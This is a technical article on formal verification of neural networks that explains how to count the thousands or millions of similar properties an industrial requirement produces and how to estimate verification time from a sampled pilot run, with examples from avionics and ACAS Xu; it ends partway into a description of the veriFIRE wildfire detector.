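# The cost of verifying thousands or millions of similar neural-network properties, and when it rules out formal methods in industry

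## Neural-network properties and how a verifier checks one

A formal verifier for neural networks is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as it should for every input in some region, including inputs nobody tested. If one proof takes four minutes, a million proofs take about 7.6 years on one processor. Industrial requirements can require this many proofs because they rarely concern a single input. A rule such as "sensor noise must not change the estimate much" needs a separate proof for each data point, and often for each sensor and noise level as well.

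In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which reported in April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the supplier Collins Aerospace applied formal methods (mathematical proof techniques for software and hardware) to a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. They could check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but they listed the tools' scalability as an open challenge.

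### Properties and queries

A property consists of an input region C and a condition P on the output. A network f has the property if

for every input x in C, the output f(x) satisfies P.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The condition is usually a set of linear inequalities, for example "output 1 is larger than output 2".

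Local robustness is the property that small changes to one given input do not change the output beyond a set limit. For a classifier the limit is that the label stays the same. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ means that each input value may change by at most δ, and all may change at once. For a network that outputs a number, such as the bearing estimator, the condition becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε, where the engineer chooses ε. Neither version requires the output at x₀ to be correct, so a network can be robust around an input that it gets wrong.

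Monotonicity is the property that the output never falls when one chosen input rises. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines it for input number i over a region A:

for all x and x′ in A that differ only in input i, with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the output should fall as the input rises, the last inequality is reversed. Wurm's examples come from credit scoring, insurance pricing and clinical decision support, where regulation can require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. The formula compares two inputs, so a verifier can check it by analysing two copies of the network whose inputs match except at i. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead checks the sign of the network's gradient over the whole input domain.

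A query is one run of a verifier on one property of one network. Properties of one network are similar if they have the same form and differ only in the data point, the region, the perturbation or the threshold. For example, checking local robustness at 10,000 recorded sensor readings, with the same δ and ε for each, involves 10,000 similar properties and normally requires 10,000 queries.

### What a query can return

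For each query, the verifier proves the property, finds a counterexample, or leaves the property unresolved. A counterexample is an input in the region for which the required condition fails. A property is unresolved if the verifier runs out of time or stops with the answer "unknown", and this outcome is not evidence that the property is true or that it is false.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output, but rounding can make the result differ between programs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that an input very close to the boundary of a property may count as a violation in one program and not in another, because the two add the same numbers in a different order. The organisers of this annual competition for verifiers therefore chose one reference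 program to evaluate counterexamples, and they put those that violate the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. Rounding also weakens proofs, because many verifiers reason as if the network computed with exact real numbers, which the deployed network does not do.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite number of tests can do. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work insufficient, because a network with continuous inputs can misbehave between the tested points. If a network is wrong on one ten-millionth of a region, 1.5 million random tests miss the fault with probability (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,500,000, or about 86%. A completed proof covers every point in the region, but no inputs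 outside it.

### A worked example with two neurons

Most of the verification literature concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron first computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z): it passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Bunel and colleagues explain verification on a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

s = x₁ + x₂

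a = max(0, s), b = max(0, −s)

y = −a − b

An example property for this network is that y > −3.5 whenever x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. A person can see that a + b is the absolute value of s, so y is never lower than −3 and the property is true. A verifier needs a method that also works when a person can't find the answer by inspection.

The simplest method is interval propagation. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value each quantity can take, one layer at a time. The sum s lies between 0 − 1 and 2 + 1, so the first neuron's input lies in [−1, 3] and the second's in [−3, 1]. After the ReLU, a lies in [0, 3] and b in [0, 1], so the output y lies in [−4, 0]. Since −4 is below −3.5, the verifier has not proved the property. It has not found a counterexample either, and none exists. Reaching y = −4 would need a = 3 and b = 1 together, but a = 3 requires s = 3 and b = 1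 requires s = −1. The intervals are valid, but they don't record that both neurons depend on s.

The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be negative or positive within the region. Both neurons here are unstable. If the first neuron's input were in [1, 5], the neuron would always pass its input on, and if it were in [−5, −1], the neuron would always output 0. In either case it would be stable and behave as a linear function. With an input in [−1, 3], it outputs 0 on part of the region and passes its input on in the rest. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) identifies ReLU layers as the main source of imprecision for this kind of analysis.

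To remedy this, the verifier splits the query into two cases, s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, and propagates the intervals again in each.

| Case | s | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 1] | [−4, 0] |
| s ≥ 0 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 0 | [−3, 0] |
| s ≤ 0 | [−1, 0] | 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |

The two cases together cover the whole region, and in both of them y stays above −3.5. The property is proved.

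Branch and bound repeats this step for as long as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of open cases. It takes one, splits it (at an unstable neuron, or by cutting the input region in two) and computes bounds on the output in each part. If the bounds guarantee the condition, that part is settled. The verifier also evaluates the network at specific inputs to look for a violation. If the requirement in the example had been y > −2.5, the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 would have ended the query, because it gives y = −3. If the bounds don't settle a part and no violation is found, the verifier keeps splitting. Once a case has fixed every neuron, the network is linear there, and linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation technique, gives the exact answer.

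### Why the number of cases can explode

Each unstable neuron offers two choices, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations. With 20 unstable neurons, that is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 cases, which would take about 17 minutes to check at one millisecond each. With 30, the query would take more than 12 days. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose logical solver may actually go through these combinations. This is why the early approach of handing the network to such a solver worked only for very small networks.

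A verifier usually needs to check far fewer cases than the maximum. The two-neuron example had up to four combinations, but one split fixed both neurons. Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed all the others. To prove one property on 42 networks, their verifier made 52,080 splits, an average of 1,240 per network.

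Geometry also rules out many combinations. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use the fact that each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and that N such boundaries in n dimensions create at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n) regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. For 20 neurons, the bound is 211 regions with two inputs and 21,700 with five. It doesn't reach the full 1,048,576 until there are 20 inputs. A network with five sensor inputs may therefore be much easier to verify than one of the same size that takes an image as input, though in deeper networks the number of regions can grow much faster than this formula allows.

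A wider input region also tends to make a property harder to verify, because it gives wider intervals, and more of them contain zero. Bunel and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on the permitted perturbation as well as the size of the network. In one robustness check by Katz and colleagues, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 14,560 seconds at δ = 0.1 for the same network and input.

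### What the NP-hardness result means for one query

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification remains hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Wurm places checking monotonicity in the same complexity class as checking that outputs stay within fixed limits, and notes that the same solvers can handle both.

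The result by Katz and colleagues concerns the worst case, so nobody can promise from a network's size alone that every query on it will finish by a certain time. It doesn't give a running time for any particular query or show that queries on trained networks are usually slow. Katz and colleagues prove it by building a special network that encodes a logic puzzle, so that verifying the network would solve the puzzle. A bearing-life estimator need not look anything like that network.

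*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier is fast on average for every network, even after random noise has changed all the weights. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, simple enumeration is close to the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. Reasonable running times therefore require heuristics or networks that suit verification. These results do not determine how well the heuristics work on a particular network, so an engineer has to measure that.

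### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete because it can keep splitting until every case is linear. An incomplete verifier is faster and its proofs are just as valid, but it may return "unknown" for a property that is true. Interval propagation without splitting is incomplete, and in the example it failed to prove a true property.

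Incomplete verifiers differ a great deal in how often they fail. A better one replaces the fixed limits on each neuron with sloping lines. For an input s in [−1, 3], the ReLU output a is never above the line 0.75(s + 1), and b is never above 0.25(3 − s). Adding the two gives a + b ≤ 0.5s + 1.5, which is at most 3. Hence y ≥ −3, and the property y > −3.5 follows without a split. Each line takes a little more computation than an interval but keeps some of the connection between the neurons. In deep networks these bounds also become loose, because small errors add up from layer to layer. Current tools therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, computes the bounds on a graphics processor and branches where they are too weak.

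A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every property only if it has unlimited time, and in practice every query has a time limit. A complete verifier that times out after four minutes leaves the property unresolved, just as an incomplete one does when it returns "unknown".

### Two kinds of scalability

When people say that formal verification does not scale, they may mean either of two things. One is that a single query can take too long when the network is large. More neurons, more inputs and wider input regions tend to produce more unstable neurons, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Most research on verifiers tries to make larger queries practical.

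Verification time also grows with the number of queries, but only linearly. Without reuse of work between queries, twice as many properties take twice as long. Linear growth is still enough to stop a project, because one requirement can produce a very large number of queries. Das and colleagues point this out for the case where an attacker may change any k pixels of an image, since each choice of pixels is a separate verification problem. Ferlez and Shoukry similarly note that checking one controller in operation may require many calls to the verifier.

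A tool's success on large networks is weak evidence that it can handle many queries. The competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe limit each benchmark to six hours in total, which is enough for 100 queries with a time limit of 3.6 minutes each. A tool can solve all 100 and win, but a million queries at 3.6 minutes each would take it almost seven years on one machine, even if it could solve every one within the time limit.

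## Counting the properties a use case requires

The number of queries depends on how many separate input regions a requirement covers, and the written requirement rarely states this. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes using the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which must turn its aircraft away from an intruder that comes too close. The network always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not when the intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance. This one rule therefore had to be counted as at least two properties.

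For one requirement, the count is

N = regions × output conditions × networks,

where "output conditions" includes only those that need a query of their own. With 1,000 regions, an upper and a lower limit that the verifier checks separately, and three candidate networks, N is 6,000. A retrained network counts as a new one. If a project has several requirements, the engineer computes N for each and adds the results. Most of the difficulty lies in the number of regions, which follows one of a few patterns.

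### One property for each data point

In the simplest pattern, N equals D, the number of data points, but the engineer must decide which points to include. Cofer uses "stability" for behavior under small disturbances around training data points, and "robustness" for behavior on inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is meant for. Both can lead to local-robustness properties in the sense used here, but around different points, so a project that must show both has to count two sets of points.

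A network with several outputs needs limits on each of them. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, combines these limits into one expression for surrogate networks, which replace slow engineering simulations:

g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

Here X is the data point, Z is any input in the region around it, and lᵢ(X) and uᵢ(X) are the lower and upper limits for output i. The property is true if g never rises above 0 in the region. Each output contributes two differences, so for a network with six outputs g is the largest of 12 differences. A verifier needs one query per data point if it accepts g as a whole, or 12 if it accepts only one inequality at a time.

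Some networks have very few inputs but need many properties. *NN4SysBench*, a collection of verification benchmarks for networks used inside computer systems, includes learned indexes, which predict the position of a record in a database from its key. Its presentation lists few input dimensions and many specification entries among the characteristics of such problems. If every key needs its own limit on the predicted position, a network with a single input needs a million properties for a database with a million records.

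### The ForMuLA study of bearing life

The EASA and Collins Aerospace project on bearings used the data-point pattern to make requirements that cover all inputs manageable. Its network estimates remaining useful life from condition indicators, which engineers derive from sensor signals to track wear. According to EASA, the estimate supports maintenance on the ground. Cofer's outline of the project lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties verified, along with a statistical check of data quality and an assessment of scalability.

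Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how they obtained a finite list of properties for such an estimator. A requirement like stability is global, which means that it concerns the whole input domain. One way to write it is

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

This formula compares every pair of neighbouring inputs, so it is very hard to verify in one query for a deep network. Kirov and colleagues instead reduced the global properties to local ones at each point in the test dataset. For stability, the local property is local robustness.

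The number of properties is then the number of test points multiplied by the number of perturbations to check at each. The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test points. In a network with five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, a box that extends 0.01 in each direction fills 0.02⁵ of the input space, or about three billionths. Even 10,000 non-overlapping boxes fill only 0.0032% of it. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space, so the boxes may cover a much larger share of the inputs the system will receive in operation, but the proofs don't establish this. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but leave empirical evidence for the reduction and a mathematical bound on the error it introduces to future work.

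Monotonicity properties also need careful counting, because Kirov and colleagues use the term differently from Wurm. They apply it to the sequence of values that one condition indicator takes within a time window, rather than to the relation between the estimated life and a single input. Such a property might cover all windows in which a vibration indicator rises steadily. An engineer would then count one property per indicator and window, whereas Wurm's definition gives one per input and region.

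Kirov and colleagues wrote the local properties as linear constraints and checked them with an existing verifier. They also developed a two-step method to scale better and leave fewer properties unresolved. It combines abstract interpretation (the family of bounding methods that includes interval propagation) with falsification by simulation, which runs the network on selected inputs to look for a counterexample. They report that their numerical results confirm that the approach can be applied to this estimator.

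EASA listed scalability as an open challenge and called for research on models with many inputs. Its summary of the project doesn't give a number of properties beyond which the methods stop being practical, or a time per property. An engineer with a similar estimator therefore has to count the properties and time a sample of them.

The competition benchmark that Collins derived from the same use case cannot replace that count. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) both describe it as three convolutional networks with three properties, but these "properties" are types, each of which can produce many queries. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published test datasets and procedures for generating properties, so a user can produce many more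 than the competition runs. The competition's six-hour limit per benchmark restricts how many queries it includes, and a certification project has no reason to stop at the same number.

### Data points, perturbation sizes and sensors

A requirement about sensor faults multiplies the data points by the faults to consider. If the engineer wants to know how the network responds to an error in any one sensor, at several magnitudes, then

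N = D × E × S,

where E is the number of perturbation sizes and S the number of sensors. With 1,000 data points, eight sizes and 20 sensors, N is 160,000.

The result depends heavily on which sensors may be wrong at the same time:

| Requirement, for 1,000 data points and 8 sizes | Calculation | N |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sensors may be wrong at once | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 |
| Any one sensor may be wrong | 1,000 × 8 × 20 | 160,000 |
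| Any two sensors may be wrong | 1,000 × 8 × 190 | 1,520,000 |

The requirement with the smallest count is also the strictest. If the output stays within its limits when all 20 sensors vary together, it also does so when only one or two of them vary. But each query then has 20 free inputs instead of one or two, so the verifier will probably take longer, and it may find a counterexample that needs 20 simultaneous faults. An engineer who chooses the 8,000 properties to save time may therefore get many failures that are irrelevant if the original requirement concerns single faults.

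The count for eight perturbation sizes is also partly redundant, because a proof for one size covers all smaller sizes around the same point, and a counterexample at one size refutes the property at every larger size. Settling all 160,000 properties therefore takes fewer than 160,000 queries, as a later section explains.

Time windows can raise the count further. Suppose the network receives the last 30 readings of each sensor. If a fault can corrupt only one reading, each sensor has 30 possible fault positions, and N grows from 160,000 to 4.8 million. If a faulty sensor can corrupt all of its readings independently, N stays at 160,000, but each query has 30 free inputs. If the fault shifts all 30 readings by the same amount, one number describes it. The engineer can then place a small linear layer in front of the network that adds this number to each reading, which leaves one free input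 per query. All three are reasonable interpretations of "the estimate must tolerate a faulty sensor", so the requirement has to specify the fault before anyone can count the properties.

### Every choice of k pixels

If a requirement allows any k of an image's n pixels to change by any amount, the number of pixel sets to check is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!).

A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so there are C(784, 3) = 784 × 783 × 782 / 6 = 80,007,984 ways to choose three of them. Each choice gives a separate region in which the three chosen pixels can take any value and the other 781 keep their original values. Any single box that a verifier checked in place of all these regions would also allow more than three pixels to change at once.

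| Pixels that may change | Sets for one 784-pixel image | Time at one millisecond per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 22 hours |
| 4 | 15,621,558,876 | 181 days |
| 5 | about 2.4 trillion | 77 years |

The 80,007,984 sets of three pixels also cover changes to only one or two pixels, because not every pixel in a set has to change. The engineer therefore doesn't need to add the rows together.

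All these figures are for a single image. A test set of 100 images with k = 3 gives about eight billion properties, which would take three months to check at one millisecond each. For small k, doubling the number of pixels also multiplies the number of sets by roughly 2ᵏ. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and about 21 trillion sets of three. Nobody can check that many sets one at a time, even with very fast queries, so any practical method has to prove many sets at once.

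### A grid over the whole input space

None of the patterns so far covers the whole input space, because each starts from selected data points. If the requirement applies everywhere, the engineer can divide the space into a grid of boxes and verify one property in each. With m intervals on each of n inputs,

N = mⁿ.

If the inputs need different resolutions, N is the product m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Neighbouring boxes share their borders, so proofs for all N boxes leave no gaps between them.

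The number of inputs matters more than anything else:

| Inputs | 10 intervals each | 20 intervals each | 40 intervals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 2.56 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 102.4 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 4.1 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10 quadrillion |

With 20 intervals per input, adding a sixth input increases the number of cells from 3.2 million to 64 million. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2ⁿ for n inputs, which is 32 for five inputs and 1,024 for ten. The method therefore suits networks with a small number of scalar sensor inputs whose minimum and maximum values are known. Cofer considers these networks the best early candidates for critical aircraft functions, and explicitly excludes image inputs.

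For some of these systems, Cofer also suggests quantising the inputs, which means rounding them to a fixed set of values before they reach the network. If the system rounds each of five inputs to one of 20 values, the network can receive only 3.2 million combinations. At one millisecond each, an engineer can test them all in less than an hour without a verifier. Rounding loses precision, however, which not every application can accept.

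### The Collins method for bounding a network's error

A grid makes it possible to verify accuracy as well as stability. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method from Collins Aerospace for networks that approximate a function over a bounded input space with few dimensions. Engineers usually estimate a network's performance on unseen data statistically, which gives a bound with a certain level of confidence. The Collins method is meant to prove that the error stays below a threshold at every point in the input space.

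The method first partitions the input space into regions. For each region, a solver based on abstract interpretation tries to prove the property that the network's error stays below the threshold throughout. Where the proof fails, the engineers sample or generate new data and divide the region into smaller ones. They use heuristics to refine the regions with as little new data as possible. Collins has so far demonstrated the method on only one avionics function, which is the kind of application it was designed for.

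A short derivation explains why smaller regions and more data can help. Let h be the function that the network f should approximate, and suppose that the engineers know its value only at the centre c of a region with half-width r. Suppose also that h changes by at most L for each unit of distance, measured by the input that changes most. Then, for every x in the region,

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − h(c)| + L·r.

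The error is therefore at most ε if the verifier proves that |f(x) − h(c)| ≤ ε − L·r. The engineers lose L·r of the permitted error because they don't know h between the data points.

With five inputs scaled from 0 to 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, dividing each input into 10 intervals gives 100,000 cells with r = 0.05. L·r is then 0.1, which uses up the whole permitted error, so only a network that is constant within each cell could pass. The function itself therefore makes this grid too coarse for this kind of proof, whatever network the engineers train. With 20 intervals per input, there are 3.2 million cells, L·r is 0.05, and half of the permitted error remains for the network. This grid may be fine enough, but each cell needs a value of h at its centre, which may come from a slow simulation. Computing those values may then take longer than the proofs.

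Splitting only the regions that fail can avoid most of this work. Suppose the engineers divide each of five inputs into four intervals, which gives 1,024 regions, and then halve every failed region along all five inputs. Each failed region becomes 32 smaller ones. If 20% of the regions fail in each round, the second round has about 6,550 queries and the third about 41,900. The three rounds total about 49,500 queries, compared with 1,048,576 for a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

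However, about 8,400 regions are still unproved at that point, and another round would add 268,000 queries. The number of unproved regions shrinks from one round to the next only if fewer than one in 32 fail. Splitting along one input at a time raises this threshold to one in two, because each failure then produces only two new regions, but reaching the same resolution takes more rounds. An engineer using adaptive refinement therefore can't calculate N in advance, though the failure rate in the first two or three rounds gives an early indication of whether the process will end.

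### Replacing the ACAS Xu table

The reference function h is easiest to handle when it is already a table. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in very large tables, and a neural network can give similar advice with much less memory. Cofer says the reason to use machine learning for simple functions that already have alternatives is to save memory or computing time. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021), which Kirov and colleagues cite, proposes a hybrid solution of this kind.

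The table provides both the grid and the correct answers. A natural property for each cell is that the network's advice anywhere inside it matches the advice stored for at least one of the cell's corners. A table with 21 values for each of five inputs has 20 intervals per input, so it has 3.2 million cells. At this resolution, the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs each, would require 144 million properties.

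A hybrid system can use the network in cells where the required property has been proved and keep the original table for the rest. If 5% of the cells remain unproved, the system has to keep the table for 160,000 cells per network. Each unresolved property therefore reduces the memory saved, but engineers can still make a claim about the whole system. They can also stop verifying when further proofs would save too little memory to justify the effort, which isn't an option for a project without a fallback.

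### Closed-loop control

Each property in the patterns above concerns a single decision by the network. A controller makes many decisions in sequence, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Proving that a network advises a turn when an intruder is near does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually verify ACAS Xu without this feedback. They propose properties and system assumptions for a benchmark that includes it, with experiments on randomly generated test cases.

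The verifier starts with a region of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It determines which outputs the network can produce in that region, and a model of the aircraft's motion gives a new region that contains every state that could follow. The verifier then analyses the network again on the new region. With R starting regions and T time steps,

N = R × T,

provided that each region leads to just one new region. For 1,000 starting regions and 20 steps, N is 20,000.

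This assumption often fails for a system that chooses between distinct actions. If the network could advise either a left or a right turn somewhere in the region, the two possibilities lead to different places and the verifier has to follow both. When each region leads to b new ones on average, the count becomes

N = R × (1 + b + b² + … + bᵀ⁻¹).

With b = 1.2, the same 1,000 regions and 20 steps require about 187,000 analyses, and with b = 2 they require just over a billion. Smaller starting regions make branching less frequent, because each is less likely to contain states with different advice, but they also increase R. The engineer has to find a compromise by trial.

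Engineers cannot list the properties beforehand, because the region at each step depends on the previous step's result. For the same reason, a computer has to take the steps of each sequence in order, though it can work on different starting regions in parallel. The regions also tend to become larger than necessary, because each one includes some states that the aircraft could never reach, and these errors accumulate. A proof over 20 steps covers only those 20 steps. If the engineers can find a condition on single decisions that guarantees safety for as long as every decision satisfies it, they can verify that condition once over the state space, and the grid formula again gives N.

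### Common counting errors

The most common mistake is to count requirements instead of queries. For example, an invented specification for a bearing-life estimator has three requirements. The estimate must be stable when any one of 10 indicators varies by any of three amounts, respond correctly to a steady rise in any indicator, and stay within an expected range in each of 50 operating conditions. With 1,000 test windows, the first requirement gives 30,000 properties, the second 10,000 and the third 50. The total for three candidate networks is 120,150. A project plan that lists these as "three properties" matches the specification but can't be used to estimate the computing time.

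File counts can mislead in the same way. Ladner and colleagues explain that one specification in the verification competition's format may contain several alternative input boxes and output conditions. An engineer could put 100 boxes into one file and count it as one query, but the verifier would still have to analyse all 100. Multiplying the number of files by a time measured on single-box files would then give a total that is far too low.

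Output conditions are easy to overlook because they often look like a single condition in the text. DNNV is a tool that translates properties into forms that different verifiers accept. *Property Reduction*, part of its documentation, gives an example involving DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images and estimates the probability of a collision. The steering angle must stay within 5 degrees to either side whenever this probability is at most 0.1. DNNV turns this requirement into two verification problems, one for violations above 5 degrees and one for violations below −5 degrees.

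For a classifier with K classes, the label stays the same only if the correct class scores higher than each of the K − 1 others. With ten classes, that means nine comparisons per image, or 90,000 for 10,000 images. The competition format allows all nine in one specification. A verifier that supports this can often share much of the computation between them, so the time per image may be far less than nine times that of one comparison. The safest approach is to define a query by the form the chosen verifier accepts, and to use that definition both to count queries and to time them.

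Grid resolution causes the largest errors, because engineers often choose it for reasons unrelated to verification, such as the precision of a sensor. A sensor that distinguishes 100 levels suggests 100 intervals, but on five inputs this gives 10 billion cells. It is better to start with the number of queries B that the project can afford and calculate the finest possible grid, which has

m = B^(1/n) intervals per input, rounded down.

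A budget of 100,000 queries allows ten intervals on each of five inputs, six on each of six inputs, or three on each of ten inputs. If three intervals are too coarse for a requirement with ten inputs, the engineer can rule out a uniform grid before running any queries.

Even if the result looks feasible, m can still change because it depends on the size of the cells. Larger cells mean fewer queries, but each query tends to take longer and is more likely to remain unresolved. With five inputs, a grid with 20 intervals per input has 32 times as many cells as a grid with 10, but it could finish sooner if most of the larger cells time out. The engineer should therefore try a random sample of cells at two or three resolutions before writing a resolution into the requirement.

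## Measuring the time per property on a sample

After counting the properties, the engineer needs to know the average time to verify one. A pilot run on a random sample of the properties gives an estimate of this time and of the share of the full set that will remain unresolved.

### Drawing the sample

The engineer first has to settle everything that affects how long a query takes: the trained network, the verifier and its settings, the form of the query, the machine and the time limit. Changing any of them later can make the measurement useless.

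The next step is to divide the properties into strata, groups whose members probably take a similar time to verify. Useful criteria are the region of the input space (or the operating condition), the perturbation size and the expected difficulty. Two indicators of difficulty are quick to compute: the number of unstable neurons that interval propagation finds, and the distance between the output at the data point and the limit it must not cross. Neither reliably predicts how long a single query will take, but both can separate groups with different average times.

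A random number generator should choose the properties within each stratum, because the first 100 entries in a file often come from the same flight or machine, and the cases engineers remember are usually unusual.

The strata don't have to contribute in proportion to their size. It often makes sense to take more queries from a small stratum that seems difficult. The estimate must then weight each stratum by its share of the full set:

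mean = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + …,

where Wₕ is the share of all properties that belong to stratum h and mₕ is the mean time measured there. Suppose that, of the 160,000 sensor-fault properties in the earlier example, the 120,000 with the six smaller perturbation sizes take 2 seconds on average and the 40,000 with the two largest take 300 seconds. An engineer who samples 100 from each group and simply averages all 200 times gets 151 seconds. The correct figure is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 300 = 76.5 seconds.

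### Running the queries and recording the results

The pilot run should use the same machine and time limit as the full run. It should also run the same number of queries in parallel, because parallel queries compete for memory and processor time. If the verifier restarts for each query in the full run, the measured time has to include startup.

For each query, the engineer records the stratum, the time and whether the verifier proved the property, refuted it or left it unresolved. For unresolved queries, the engineer also records the reason. A longer time limit may help after a timeout, and a larger machine may help if the verifier ran out of memory, but neither helps if an incomplete verifier returned "unknown" after two seconds.

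It is also worth running every counterexample through the network before recording the property as refuted. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed verifier, as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Most came from one benchmark, so a tool can be reliable on one kind of network and fail often on another.

Proved and refuted properties need separate averages because finding a counterexample often takes much less time than finding a proof. If engineers retrain the network and remove the faults, properties that were quickly refuted now have to be proved, so the mean time can rise even though the network has improved.

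### Why the mean matters more than the median

The total time for N queries is N times their mean time. It can't be calculated from the median, which is the time within which half of the queries finish. Suppose that 90% of 100,000 queries take 1 second each and the other 10% take 1,000 seconds each. The median is 1 second and the mean is 100.9 seconds. Multiplying the median by 100,000 gives 28 hours of computing, but the total is 117 days.

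The median still describes a typical query, and a mean well above it is a sign that a few slow queries take up most of the total time. Verification times are often this uneven because some queries need no splitting and others may split into a very large number of cases.

Uneven times also call for a larger sample. In the example, ten random queries have a 35% chance of including none of the slow ones (0.9¹⁰), and the engineer would then estimate a mean of 1 second, too low by a factor of 100. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error,

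SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the measured times and n the number of queries. The true mean usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. Here s is about 300 seconds, so 100 queries give the mean to within about 60 seconds either way and 1,000 queries to within about 19. For a first decision, 100 may be enough. If the project can afford 10 seconds per property, it doesn't matter much whether the mean is 50 or 150.

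### How timeouts hide part of the cost

A query that reaches its time limit has used the machine for the whole of that time. The mean that governs the cost of a run is therefore

mean = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n,

where a query that timed out counts with the full limit. A query that ended early with "unknown" counts with the time it actually used. Two other calculations are common and give lower figures. One leaves the timeouts out and averages only the resolved queries. The other adds up the times of the resolved queries and divides by the number of all queries, which amounts to counting each timeout as zero seconds.

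Even the correct mean measures only how long the queries take with that limit. It is a lower bound on the mean time needed to resolve them all, because the queries that timed out would have needed an unknown amount of extra time. An engineer can learn more by rerunning a few of the unresolved queries with a limit several times as long. A longer limit may be worthwhile if most of them finish, but is unlikely to help much if none does.

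The full set of queries may include timeouts even if a pilot run has none. If none of n random queries times out, the true share of timeouts is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 100 queries it could still be as high as 3%. With a four-hour limit, a 3% share would add 432 seconds to the mean time per query, which could be far more than all the other queries contribute.

The pilot run should use the longest time limit the project might accept. From the recorded times, the engineer can then calculate the mean and the unresolved share for any shorter limit, but not for a longer one, without running anything again. The pilot run's total machine time is at most the number of queries multiplied by the limit, or 100 machine-hours for 100 queries with a one-hour limit.

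### The veriFIRE wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) reports results and average times for two sets of about 2,000 similar properties of an industrial network. The project is a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the defence company Elbit Systems. The network is part of an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. It has 92,481 parameters, takes two 25-by-25-pixel images of the same place at different times, and outputs a score for how likely it is that a fire has appeared in the second image.

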